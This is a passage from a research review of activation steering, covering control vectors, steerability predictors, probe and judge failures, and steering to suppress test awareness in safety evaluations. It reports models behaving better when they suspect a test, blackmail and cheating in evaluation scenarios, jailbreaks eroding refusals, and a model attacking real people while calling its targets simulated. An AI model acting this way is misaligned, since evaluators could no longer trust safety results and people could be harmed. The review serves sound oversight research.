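Both predictions fail. The full-size vectors from the first section do work, and they are 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. These ratios are larger than the relative strengths in the previous section because they divide by the length of the natural change instead of the length of the stream. For example, if two runs each have a stream of length 100 but differ by only 2, a vector of length 50 is half as long as the stream and 25 times as long as the natural change.

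The last three rows show whether the vector's direction matters or only its size. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a clear effect. In Qwen, the vector for another task worked slightly better than the right one, and only the random direction was much weaker. Without these comparisons, an experimenter would have credited Qwen's past-tense direction with an effect that other directions also produce.

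The single-layer copy may fail for a reason unrelated to how steering works. The shuffled examples are still in the prompt, so later layers can recompute the wrong task from them, much as LLaDA recomputed its progress. Shih and colleagues accept that a natural task state could exist at another token or layer, or be spread over several. They claim only that the effective vectors did not work by recreating the natural activation at the edited layer. The results also don't show that Qwen models are generally less selective than Llama models, because the study tested only one task and layer in each model.

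### What a random vector can rule out

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. If the steering vector has a larger effect, researchers often conclude that the effect is specific to the concept. *SteerCheck* explains that this comparison is weak because a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. A larger effect therefore shows only that the steering vector works better than directions almost unrelated to it. Other directions that point partly the same way might work nearly as well.

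Equal length doesn't mean equal disturbance either, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. The researchers therefore match vectors on their unintended side effects. They measure how much each vector changes the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For small edits,

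side effect ≈ ½ α² S(v)

where α is the steering strength and S(v) is the model's sensitivity to the direction v. If the model is four times as sensitive to the steering vector as to a random vector of the same length, the steering vector causes four times the side effects at equal strength. Halving its strength makes them equal. Any remaining difference in the target behaviour can't then come from a difference in general disruption, at least as measured on those prompts.

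Adding a random vector can change a model's output. In a story-writing experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measure of social content by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The UK AI Security Institute had a more serious problem, according to gentic.news: unrelated control vectors changed a model's behaviour as much as the vectors being tested. One control vector is therefore too few, because its effect could be unusually large or small.

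### Controls that keep the original direction

A stricter control uses the same pairs of examples as the steering vector but randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as positive:

control vector = mean of εᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This seems to remove the concept while keeping everything else about the examples.

In practice, randomizing the signs may remove very little. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference d, and the random signs come out as 56 pluses and 44 minuses. The average is 0.12d, which points in exactly the original direction. Scaling this control up to the steering vector's length makes the two identical. If there are more minuses than pluses, the control becomes the exact opposite of the steering vector. Using more pairs makes the average shorter but doesn't change its direction.

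Real differences are not identical, but they can be similar enough to cause the same problem. The more closely they align with their average, the more of the original direction the relabelled controls tend to keep. Braun linked closer alignment to better steering, so the vectors most likely to work may also be the hardest to test with these controls.

In its main experiment, *SteerCheck* tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who were wrong. The vector raised the model's score for the correct response by 4.23. It was compared with three kinds of control, 320 of each, all matched on side effects.

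| Control | Effect exceeded by only 5% of controls | Controls that beat the vector | Cosine with the vector above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mix of the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Randomly relabelled pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The steering vector failed the comparison in the last row because the researchers had set a strict threshold in advance and four relabelled controls did better. All four controls were nearly copies of the vector, with cosine similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93, so its failure against them is weak evidence that it lacks a specific effect.

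Across all 960 controls, the effect rose with the cosine, and exactly reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90, so direction mattered. But controls with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 per cent of the full effect. Even the random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the full effect, perhaps because almost any disturbance made the model less likely to agree. Many directions could therefore have been wrongly identified as the one that stops the model agreeing with mistaken users. This analysis came after the main test and covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

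The vector also failed a test of its weakest results. On the seventh-worst of 128 test items, it lowered the score by 1.5, which was not reliably better than any of the three kinds of control. The researchers don't know how easily a good vector could pass this test, but a vector for switching from English to French passed all the tests in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Changing the context to expose a bias

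A different kind of test in *SteerCheck* resembles the move swap. For each of 64 facts, the user states the fact wrongly in one prompt and correctly in another. A vector that promotes factual accuracy should improve the answer to the first prompt and leave the answer to the second unchanged. The researchers scored two models in two ways each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered that score when the user was right. We would expect this pattern from a vector that makes the model contradict the user.

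According to human ratings of short written answers, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, without a meaningful loss when the user was right. Qwen showed no reliable gain. But Qwen had done better on the score-based tests, passing one while DeepSeek failed both.

Raj applied side-effect matching in a broader study and reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 109 steering settings in four models, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors matched on length, random vectors matched on side effects, and relabelled vectors all had average effects near zero. The average for the relabelled vectors means little, because roughly half of them should point with the original vector and half against it, so their effects would cancel out. The random vectors are better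 evidence that general disruption can't explain the gains.

Those gains came from multiple-choice questions, and only some carried over to written answers. Steering could increase or decrease how much the models flattered or agreed with users. Steering towards refusal didn't make them refuse more, and steering either towards or away from hallucination slightly increased hallucination.

A multiple-choice format can hide a bias toward particular answer letters. To test for this, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked models to judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering vectors with these answers at A, B and C, then tested the same vectors with the answers in other positions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. If steering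 works through the meaning of the answers, the values in the last column should stay high.

| Answers at A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vector mostly still favoured the old letter. In the last row, this moved the models away from the intended meaning, so an edit that had worked well under the original arrangement had the opposite effect under a new one. The part of the vector in the directions that most affect the choice of letter made up only 15 per cent of its squared length but accounted for 96 per cent of the letter effect. Removing that part didn't make the rest follow the meaning any better.

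This did not hold in a fuller test that also varied the order of the options and their symbols, where Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On a different task, judging whether an action was bad, acceptable or good, the four models on average also followed the meaning more. However, when Shih and colleagues reassigned the labels for their language tasks, the steering effect didn't follow the new assignment in either Qwen or Llama, even though the unsteered models usually followed it.

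Most behaviours have no known rule like the one for turning the coin, so an experimenter can't predict exactly what a changed state should do next. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose comparing internal states by how the model responds to many possible follow-up tasks, such as comparing, reversing or updating the same information. They choose the follow-up only after recording the state, so the state can't contain an answer prepared for that task. Two states that lead to the same answer now may lead to different answers on later tasks. Their tests used structured problems, and applying the method to a trait such as honesty would require follow-up tasks that depend on that trait in a known way.

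Even models without special training may have suitable states to edit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, hold a small set of concepts in a form that many later computations can use. Suppressing this set left the models able to write fluently but impaired more complex reasoning. A steering vector may still change the answer directly without changing these concepts, so the existence of a usable state doesn't show that an edit changed it.

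If an edit changes such a state, its effect should carry over to new tasks that use the same state, unless later layers repair or oppose the change. There is no reason to expect this of an edit that only biases the answer, and the effect of an edit that works through a dormant pathway may not carry over either. In the coin task, an edit that changes the stored side and an edit that pushes the answer towards tails would both get every answer right on a test where no move turns the coin over. The second edit would give the wrong answer if a move did turn it over.

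## Whether a failure can be foreseen or caught

A silent failure does less harm if someone can predict it before using the edit, or detect it before relying on the output. Three papers from 2026 try to predict when steering will work, two of them for whole concepts and layers and the third for single attempts.

### Forecasts for a concept or a layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, from April, uses the readability score from the discussion of model size, which is the share of prompts for which the right word can be read directly from an intermediate layer. The paper compared each concept's best score at any layer with the most that steering raised the probability of the target word. It tested 24 concepts, each a pair of one-word answers such as "Europe" and "Asia", on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 means that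 both measures rank the concepts in the same order.

Some of this accuracy comes simply from separating concepts that score near zero, which hardly respond to steering, from the rest. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was at least 0.84 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The 24 pairs also shared a format. For concepts whose prompts differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Behaviours such as honesty and refusal probably differ from each other at least as much.

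Steering can fail even when a concept can be read from the model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-2B, the score for odd and even numbers was 0.27, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01. When the steering vector itself was passed through the output step, more than 13,000 other words ranked above "odd".

The same score helps to choose a layer, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. People often steer at the middle layer, but in Gemma-2-2B a vector for "Paris" had no effect there. At layer 22, where the score was highest, the same vector made the model place Big Ben in Paris. A trained probe would have been a poor way to choose the layer, because it could classify the answers with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. All the main tests used one-word answers, so the score's usefulness for longer behaviours is still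 uncertain.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September, starts from the examples used to build the vector. Its best predictor is a ratio of signal to noise:

separation = ‖v‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

where v is the steering vector and each variance is summed over all dimensions. The paper measured steerability as the rate at which the average lead of the desired answer grew with steering strength. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets, separation correlated with steerability at between 0.69 and 0.82. Directional agreement, the measure that Braun used, did nearly as well. The correlation was still 0.74 when the paper allowed for differences between datasets, and again when it allowed for differences between layers, so separation is informative about both.

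Correlations of this size leave between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. The paper tested only vectors made by averaging and didn't test written answers. It also predicts only an average effect, which can hide cases where the effect reverses.

### Forecasts for a single attempt

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (June 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues predict whether a given combination of prompt, concept and steering strength will work. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer is incoherent). Its labels agreed well with human raters' labels on a sample of 600 answers.

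The predictor needs only the first six tokens of the answer. It runs the model over these tokens with and without the vector and compares the activations at seven layers. The direction in which the activations moved mattered more to the prediction than how far they moved.

For vectors made by averaging, the predictor's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three outcomes (success, under-steering and over-steering), and a perfect score is 1. The predictor misclassified between 20 and 37 per cent of successes as under-steered. For safety uses, this error is less serious than accepting a failure as a success, since it only means discarding an edit that would have worked. The predictor correctly identified 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered answers but only 68 to 77 per cent of under-steered ones,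 and some of those it missed would be accepted as successes.

Forecasts for concepts and layers can help someone choose an edit, but relying on that edit for safety requires a forecast for each input, in the context where the model is running. Fan and colleagues come closest to providing this, but their concepts are formats, tones, topics and personas, and none involves deception or refusal. Their labels also have no category for an edit that has the opposite of its intended effect, which would usually count as under-steering, or for one that succeeds by an unintended route. A predictor trained on these labels therefore can't learn to detect either case.

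The predictor is more useful for finding a good edit strength. A search that used it to rank the candidate strengths, and fully tested at most 20 of them, reached about 98 per cent of the best possible success rate while generating 11 per cent as much text as a full search.

### Checks for each outcome

Forecasts miss many failures, so an experimenter also has to test the edit. Different checks expose each of the four kinds of failure described in the first section.

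| Outcome | Checks that can expose it |
|---|---|
| No effect on the output | Results for each input, a sweep of strengths |
| A later layer undoes the edit | Probe readings at several later layers |
| A reversed or different effect | Results for each input, full written answers |
| The right output by an unintended route | Control vectors, contexts unlike those used to build the vector |

Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether it failed only because it was too weak. In Fan and colleagues' data, the success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased, and the best range varied greatly between concepts. Hu and colleagues used such tests to choose which layers of reasoning models to edit so that the models would recheck their work less. They kept a layer only if every strength reduced rechecking, stronger edits generally reduced it more, and no edit caused the output to collapse.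 Only 14 of 44 layers passed in one model and 2 of 34 in another. They warn that even these layers are reliable only within the range tested, and that testing layers one at a time doesn't guarantee that editing several together is safe.

Probe readings can show an edit fading with depth. But even if the reading persists, the model may not be using the value, as the probe with 93 per cent accuracy illustrates. Control vectors help to show whether the direction matters, though *SteerCheck* found that the usual random ones are a weak test.

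A vector can perform differently on multiple-choice questions than in full written answers. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no increase in written refusals. The vector for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, failed on multiple choice but made the written answers more sycophantic. Average scores can also leave out some failures. Raj compared answers in sets of three, with one steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one answer hadn't ended by the 4,096-token limit. Raj removed those sets before scoring, which was reasonable but left these failures out of the average.

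*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the clearest reason to test unfamiliar contexts. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included such refusals in the examples used to build the vectors. They then added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to the harmful requests. The table shows the results before and after steering with an averaged vector. Safety is 1 minus a harmfulness score from a separate model.

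| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Someone who tested only as far as the third column would have concluded that the edit was useful and reduced safety only slightly. When jailbreaks were added, safety fell in every model under all five steering methods. In Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests probably affected both. None of the three predictors is designed to flag this failure, because the vector had its intended effect.

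### An edit that passes on average

In this invented case, a vector is meant to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong. The test has 160 short questions in which the user makes a false claim, and 40 prompts in which the user misreports an attached document. An answer is correct if it corrects the user.

| Prompts | Correct before | Correct after | Newly correct | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
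| 160 short questions | 80 | 136 | 60 | 4 |
| 40 with a document | 20 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| All 200 | 100 | 144 | 61 | 17 |

Overall accuracy rises from 50 to 72 per cent, so the edit passes. The results for each input show that 17 answers became wrong, 13 of them on prompts with a document, where accuracy fell from 50 to 20 per cent.

The other checks help explain why. The edit isn't too weak, since 14 of the 40 document answers are correct at half strength and only 2 at double strength. Later layers don't seem to have undone it, since a probe shows the same shift near the last layer as just after the edit, in both groups. General disruption is an unlikely cause, because random vectors with equal side effects leave 18 to 21 document answers correct.

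In its written answers, the steered model often disputes the document as well as the user, which suggests that the vector promotes contradiction instead of accuracy. The experimenter therefore tries 100 new prompts in which the user is right. The model agrees with the user in 95 of them without the edit and in 60 with it. Some of the 60 earlier improvements on short questions may then have come from the same tendency to contradict, which gave the right answer because every user in that group was wrong.

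### When the probe or the judge fails

These checks depend on probes and judges, which may fail in the same unfamiliar context as the edit. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe for harmful requests, applied to a new set of prompts, flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The threshold chosen on one dataset didn't suit another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored only 63 on another set with the same model, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

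Probes don't always degrade badly when the context changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a fixed probe for detecting when a model mixes up which item goes with which. The probe identified these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, surrounding text or amount of interfering material changed, and in five of six when two changes were combined. But this is a modest standard, and a probe could meet it and still miss many errors.

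Steering can also make probes unreliable. If a probe measures roughly the same direction that the steering vector adds, the edit will change the probe's reading whether or not the model uses the change. A probe trained on ordinary activations may also be inaccurate on the unusual ones that a strong edit produces.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that unfamiliar data remains a problem both for probes and for language models used as judges in their place. Judges can also fail for mundane reasons. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes reasoning models that ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. The software recorded a default score for each empty answer, so the monitor appeared to be working.

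The best response is to have people score a sample of answers from each new context and to count missing verdicts as failures. Gao and colleagues did the first on 180 answers, and the scores from their panel of three judges correlated with the human scores at 0.93. These two steps make the objection manageable for contexts the experimenter can sample, but they don't help with a context nobody has anticipated, because there are no answers to score.

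### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an edit fails on a share p of inputs. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an edit succeeds in all of 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight successes less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

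The experimenter has to fix the layer and strength before these trials begin, as Raj did. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 300 apparent successes rises to about 2 per cent.

The calculation applies only to the mix of contexts sampled. If a fifth of the prompts include a document, as in the invented case, 300 trials contain about 60 such prompts. If none of those 60 trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for prompts with a document is about 5 per cent. The calculation gives no bound for contexts missing from the sample.

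Reusing test material also reduces the number of independent trials. Goyal and Daumé ran 2,500 jailbreak tests by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. If every test had been clean, the simple formula would have given a bound of about 0.1 per cent. But if the outcome depended only on the jailbreak, there would have been only 25 independent trials, and the bound would have been about 11 per cent. Even that figure assumes that future jailbreaks resemble a random draw from the same source, whereas an attacker can keep trying new ones until one works.

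## Steering in safety evaluations

The previous section's bound on the failure rate assumes that the model treats a trial like any other input. If a model behaves well because it detects a safety test, even thousands of trials without a failure are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Some evaluators have therefore started to steer models during tests. They suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, run the same scenarios again and check whether its behaviour changes.

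### Why evaluators want to suppress test awareness

By October 2025, test awareness had undermined one of Anthropic's standard evaluations, which tempts a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic left out the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

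*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B resembles Claude in this respect. The paper's probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in the model, and they correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests.

Recognising an evaluation matters only if it changes what the model does, and in at least one recent model it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered one environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to dismiss.

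An evaluator can add a line to the prompt, but can't delete a suspicion that the model forms by itself. Telling the model that the scenario is real might make it more suspicious. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives another reason to prefer steering: training a model on its written reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions.

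### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would act if it believed it was deployed, so researchers have nothing to check a steered result against. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, addressed this by training a model to behave differently in tests. They first continued its pretraining on documents saying that it wrote Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a program) when tested but not when deployed, and that it knew a certain cue always meant a test. They then used expert iteration, which trains a model on selected examples of its own output, to make it write type hints in test settings.

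The trained model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it act as if deployed even when the test cue was present.

Hua and colleagues had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't contain the link between tests and type hints that the model learned later. A vector built from the trained model might have worked by suppressing type hints directly, but this one more likely carried a general distinction between being tested and being deployed. Developers could also build the vector from an early checkpoint, before later training encourages the model to hide that it has recognised a test.

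This is the best evidence that the method can work, but it involved a harmless habit, adding type hints, and an unmistakable cue. A frontier model probably recognises a test from many weak cues, such as an implausible company or a secret that is too easy to find. Blackmail also requires carrying out a plan over many steps, whereas adding type hints is a matter of style.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

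Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that internal signs of test awareness had grown during the later stages of training and that SAE latents related to evaluations had become more active. The researchers steered with some of those latents and with vectors from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one saying that the scenario is fictional and one saying that it is real. Steering made the model mention less often that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects on the model's behavior in scenarios designed to tempt it and in longer simulated conversations. These effects were mixed and depended on the vector.

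The method is easier to assess in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, where researchers used four vectors. Two came from prompts by Hua and colleagues that contrast evaluation with deployment. The third was based on the contrast between an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and an AI having a conversation, and the fourth on the contrast between fiction and reality. As controls, the researchers used pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

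They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. These subtractions can add up across layers. If the vectors at ten layers near the middle point the same way, together they remove about one full activation length, unless later layers restore some of it.

| Evaluation | Result of suppressing test awareness |
|---|---|
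| Automated audits in simulated conversations | Moderate rise in misconduct with the testing-versus-conversation vector, much smaller effects with the others |
| Research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, blackmail | Misconduct stayed near zero |
| Misleading a user on instruction, flattering a user | Scores stayed near zero |
| Biology questions, to detect deliberate underperformance | No significant change |

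In the audits, the rise was largest for cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. It took Opus 4.6 above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but still below Sonnet 4.5's.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. The second is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a request for misuse. If so, the suspicion would also guard against misuse in deployment, and the edit removed a working safeguard. The second explanation would account for why the rise was concentrated in misuse, where a suspicious model is more likely to refuse.

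The choice of vector is a further difficulty, because only one of the four had a clear effect. Suppose the labels on the vectors meant nothing. The largest effect would then be equally likely to come from any of them, so with four intended vectors and k controls, it would come from an intended one with probability

4 / (4 + k)

This probability is one half with four controls, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 76. Anthropic used several controls. Its error bars reflect variation between transcripts, but not variation due to which vectors were chosen. However, the vector that raised misconduct also made the model mention tests less, as expected if the method works.

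In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being evaluated or only its mentions of it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and gave the activations at those tokens to an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. They counted an answer as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being evaluated. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, which still remained fairly high.

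This measure makes a remaining rate hard to interpret. If a share q of tokens produces such a description, independently of one another, the share of answers that count as aware is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

When q falls from 10 to 2 per cent, the share of aware answers falls only from 99 to 64 per cent. An oracle that was wrong on 2 per cent of tokens would also mark 64 per cent of answers as aware for a model with no awareness. The edit may therefore have worked better than the rate suggests, although the distortion is smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

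Some evaluation awareness is also likely to remain because subtracting a fixed vector removes the same amount from every input. If awareness measures 3 in a contrived scenario and 0.5 in a routine conversation, subtracting 1 leaves 2 in the scenario and takes the conversation to −0.5, a value that ordinary inputs may never produce. Blackmail is one of Anthropic's more contrived scenarios, so a fixed subtraction is especially likely to remove too little awareness there.

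In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR also recommended a deeper investigation of test awareness.

According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic again studied suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

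More recently, Anthropic has also read test awareness from activations with a tool introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One part of the tool describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of this kind linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 35 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Readings alone can't provide that estimate, because it depends on what the model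 would have done without the awareness.

### A control vector about a bookshelf

The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights. The team used the blackmail scenario and applied each vector at all layers. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, gives the main comparisons but not the rates or the number of vectors.

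One control vector was built from two sentences about a woman placing a book, one with the bottom shelf and one with the top shelf. It affected blackmail about as much as a vector built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail and often wrote that it was being evaluated.

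These opposite effects suggest more than general disruption, which would be unlikely to reverse when the vector's sign is flipped. The shelf vector may overlap by chance with the direction for test awareness. Alternatively, GLM-5 may be so close to the boundary between blackmail and suspicion in this scenario that many different vectors can move it either way. The team could test these explanations by removing the part of the shelf vector that lies along the evaluation vector and steering with the rest. If the effect disappeared, overlap would be the better explanation.

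A rise in blackmail under the evaluation vector is weak evidence that the contrast between evaluation and deployment caused it. A matching fall in spoken awareness adds little, since blackmail and awareness were related in the same way under the shelf vector.

Blackmail also didn't always rise or fall steadily with steering strength. A single vector could make the model mention tests less and also make misconduct rarer among the answers that didn't mention them. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but it advises caution about safety claims based on steering.

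The problem may be less severe in Opus 4.6, where Anthropic's unrelated vectors had much smaller effects on the audits than the testing-versus-conversation vector did. That comparison doesn't extend to the blackmail scenario, because Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone under any vector.

### When suspecting a test makes conduct worse

A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, although the method is usually motivated by the fear that it will behave better. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* found that, without steering, the reasoning model QwQ complied with 36.2 per cent of harmful requests framed as real and 69.7 per cent of those framed as hypothetical. Steering it towards test awareness raised these figures to 56.3 and 85.2 per cent, perhaps because a request seems harmless if it is only a test. The same research, under the title *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*,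 found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

Behaviour in suspected tests can also vary within one model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, readings from an early snapshot include cases where the model privately treated a scenario as a test and behaved well anyway. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action. Most of these transcripts came from a set that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

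A model's behavior in a safety evaluation also depends on how it represents the test's purpose. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Both kinds of prompt imply an assessment, but steering with the vector still changed the model's behavior in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage. It had little effect in a scenario about blackmail.

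A quick replication in the comments on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* suggests that this contrast combined two differences, the type of evaluator and the grading criterion. The original vector raised the model's score for power-seeking from 19 to 33, while a random vector raised it to 24. A vector for the type of evaluator alone raised it to 42, and one for the grading criterion alone lowered it to 13. A contrast between testing and deployment could likewise combine differences in purpose, realism and audience. The institute's preliminary results on GLM-5 suggest that vectors aimed at the purpose of a test may work at least as well as those that suppress awareness altogether.

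Test awareness may also be more an excuse for misconduct than a cause of it. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Removing its belief that the targets were simulated might therefore not have stopped it. The researchers recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated.

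### What a rise in misconduct permits

If steering increases misconduct, the model can produce that behaviour from at least one internal state. This is useful to know even if an unrelated vector has the same effect. An evaluator who sees blackmail when steering with the shelf vector has learnt that the model's good conduct in that scenario is fragile, and can look for ordinary prompts that also cause it to blackmail.

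However, the misconduct rate under steering is not an estimate of the rate in deployment. Steering may remove suspicions that the model would rightly have about a dangerous request from a real user, or put the model in a state that never occurs in deployment. The rate also depends on the steering strength. Suppose misconduct is 2 per cent without steering and 4, 9 and 6 per cent at three increasing strengths. There is no way to tell from these results which rate, if any, matches deployment, and reporting the highest would be arbitrary. Anthropic chose a strength of 0.1 for Opus 4.6 because it was roughly the most the model could take before its output became abnormal. This criterion limits damage to the model but does not establish that its behaviour matches deployment.

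A better rule would be to measure the model's test awareness on a sample of real deployment transcripts, then choose the steering strength that brings its awareness in the test scenarios to the same level. This would keep the choice of strength from being arbitrary, though the edited activations could still differ from natural ones in other ways.

### What an unchanged rate permits

Developers hope to see an unchanged rate, but it is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test. But the edit may also have left that suspicion in place, changed only what the model writes about it, or had opposite effects on different inputs that cancel out in the average.

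Partial suppression alone can hide a serious problem. Let a be the share of runs in which the model still recognises the test, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. Only the other runs then test its conduct, so after n clean runs the previous section's bound of about 3/n rises to

3 / (n (1 − a))

If 300 runs show no misbehaviour, the 95 per cent upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is about 1 per cent. If steering removes the model's awareness of being tested in only a tenth of those runs, the bound for an unaware model is about 10 per cent, because only 30 runs count. The near-zero blackmail rate in Opus 4.6 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because unspoken awareness remained common by Anthropic's measure.

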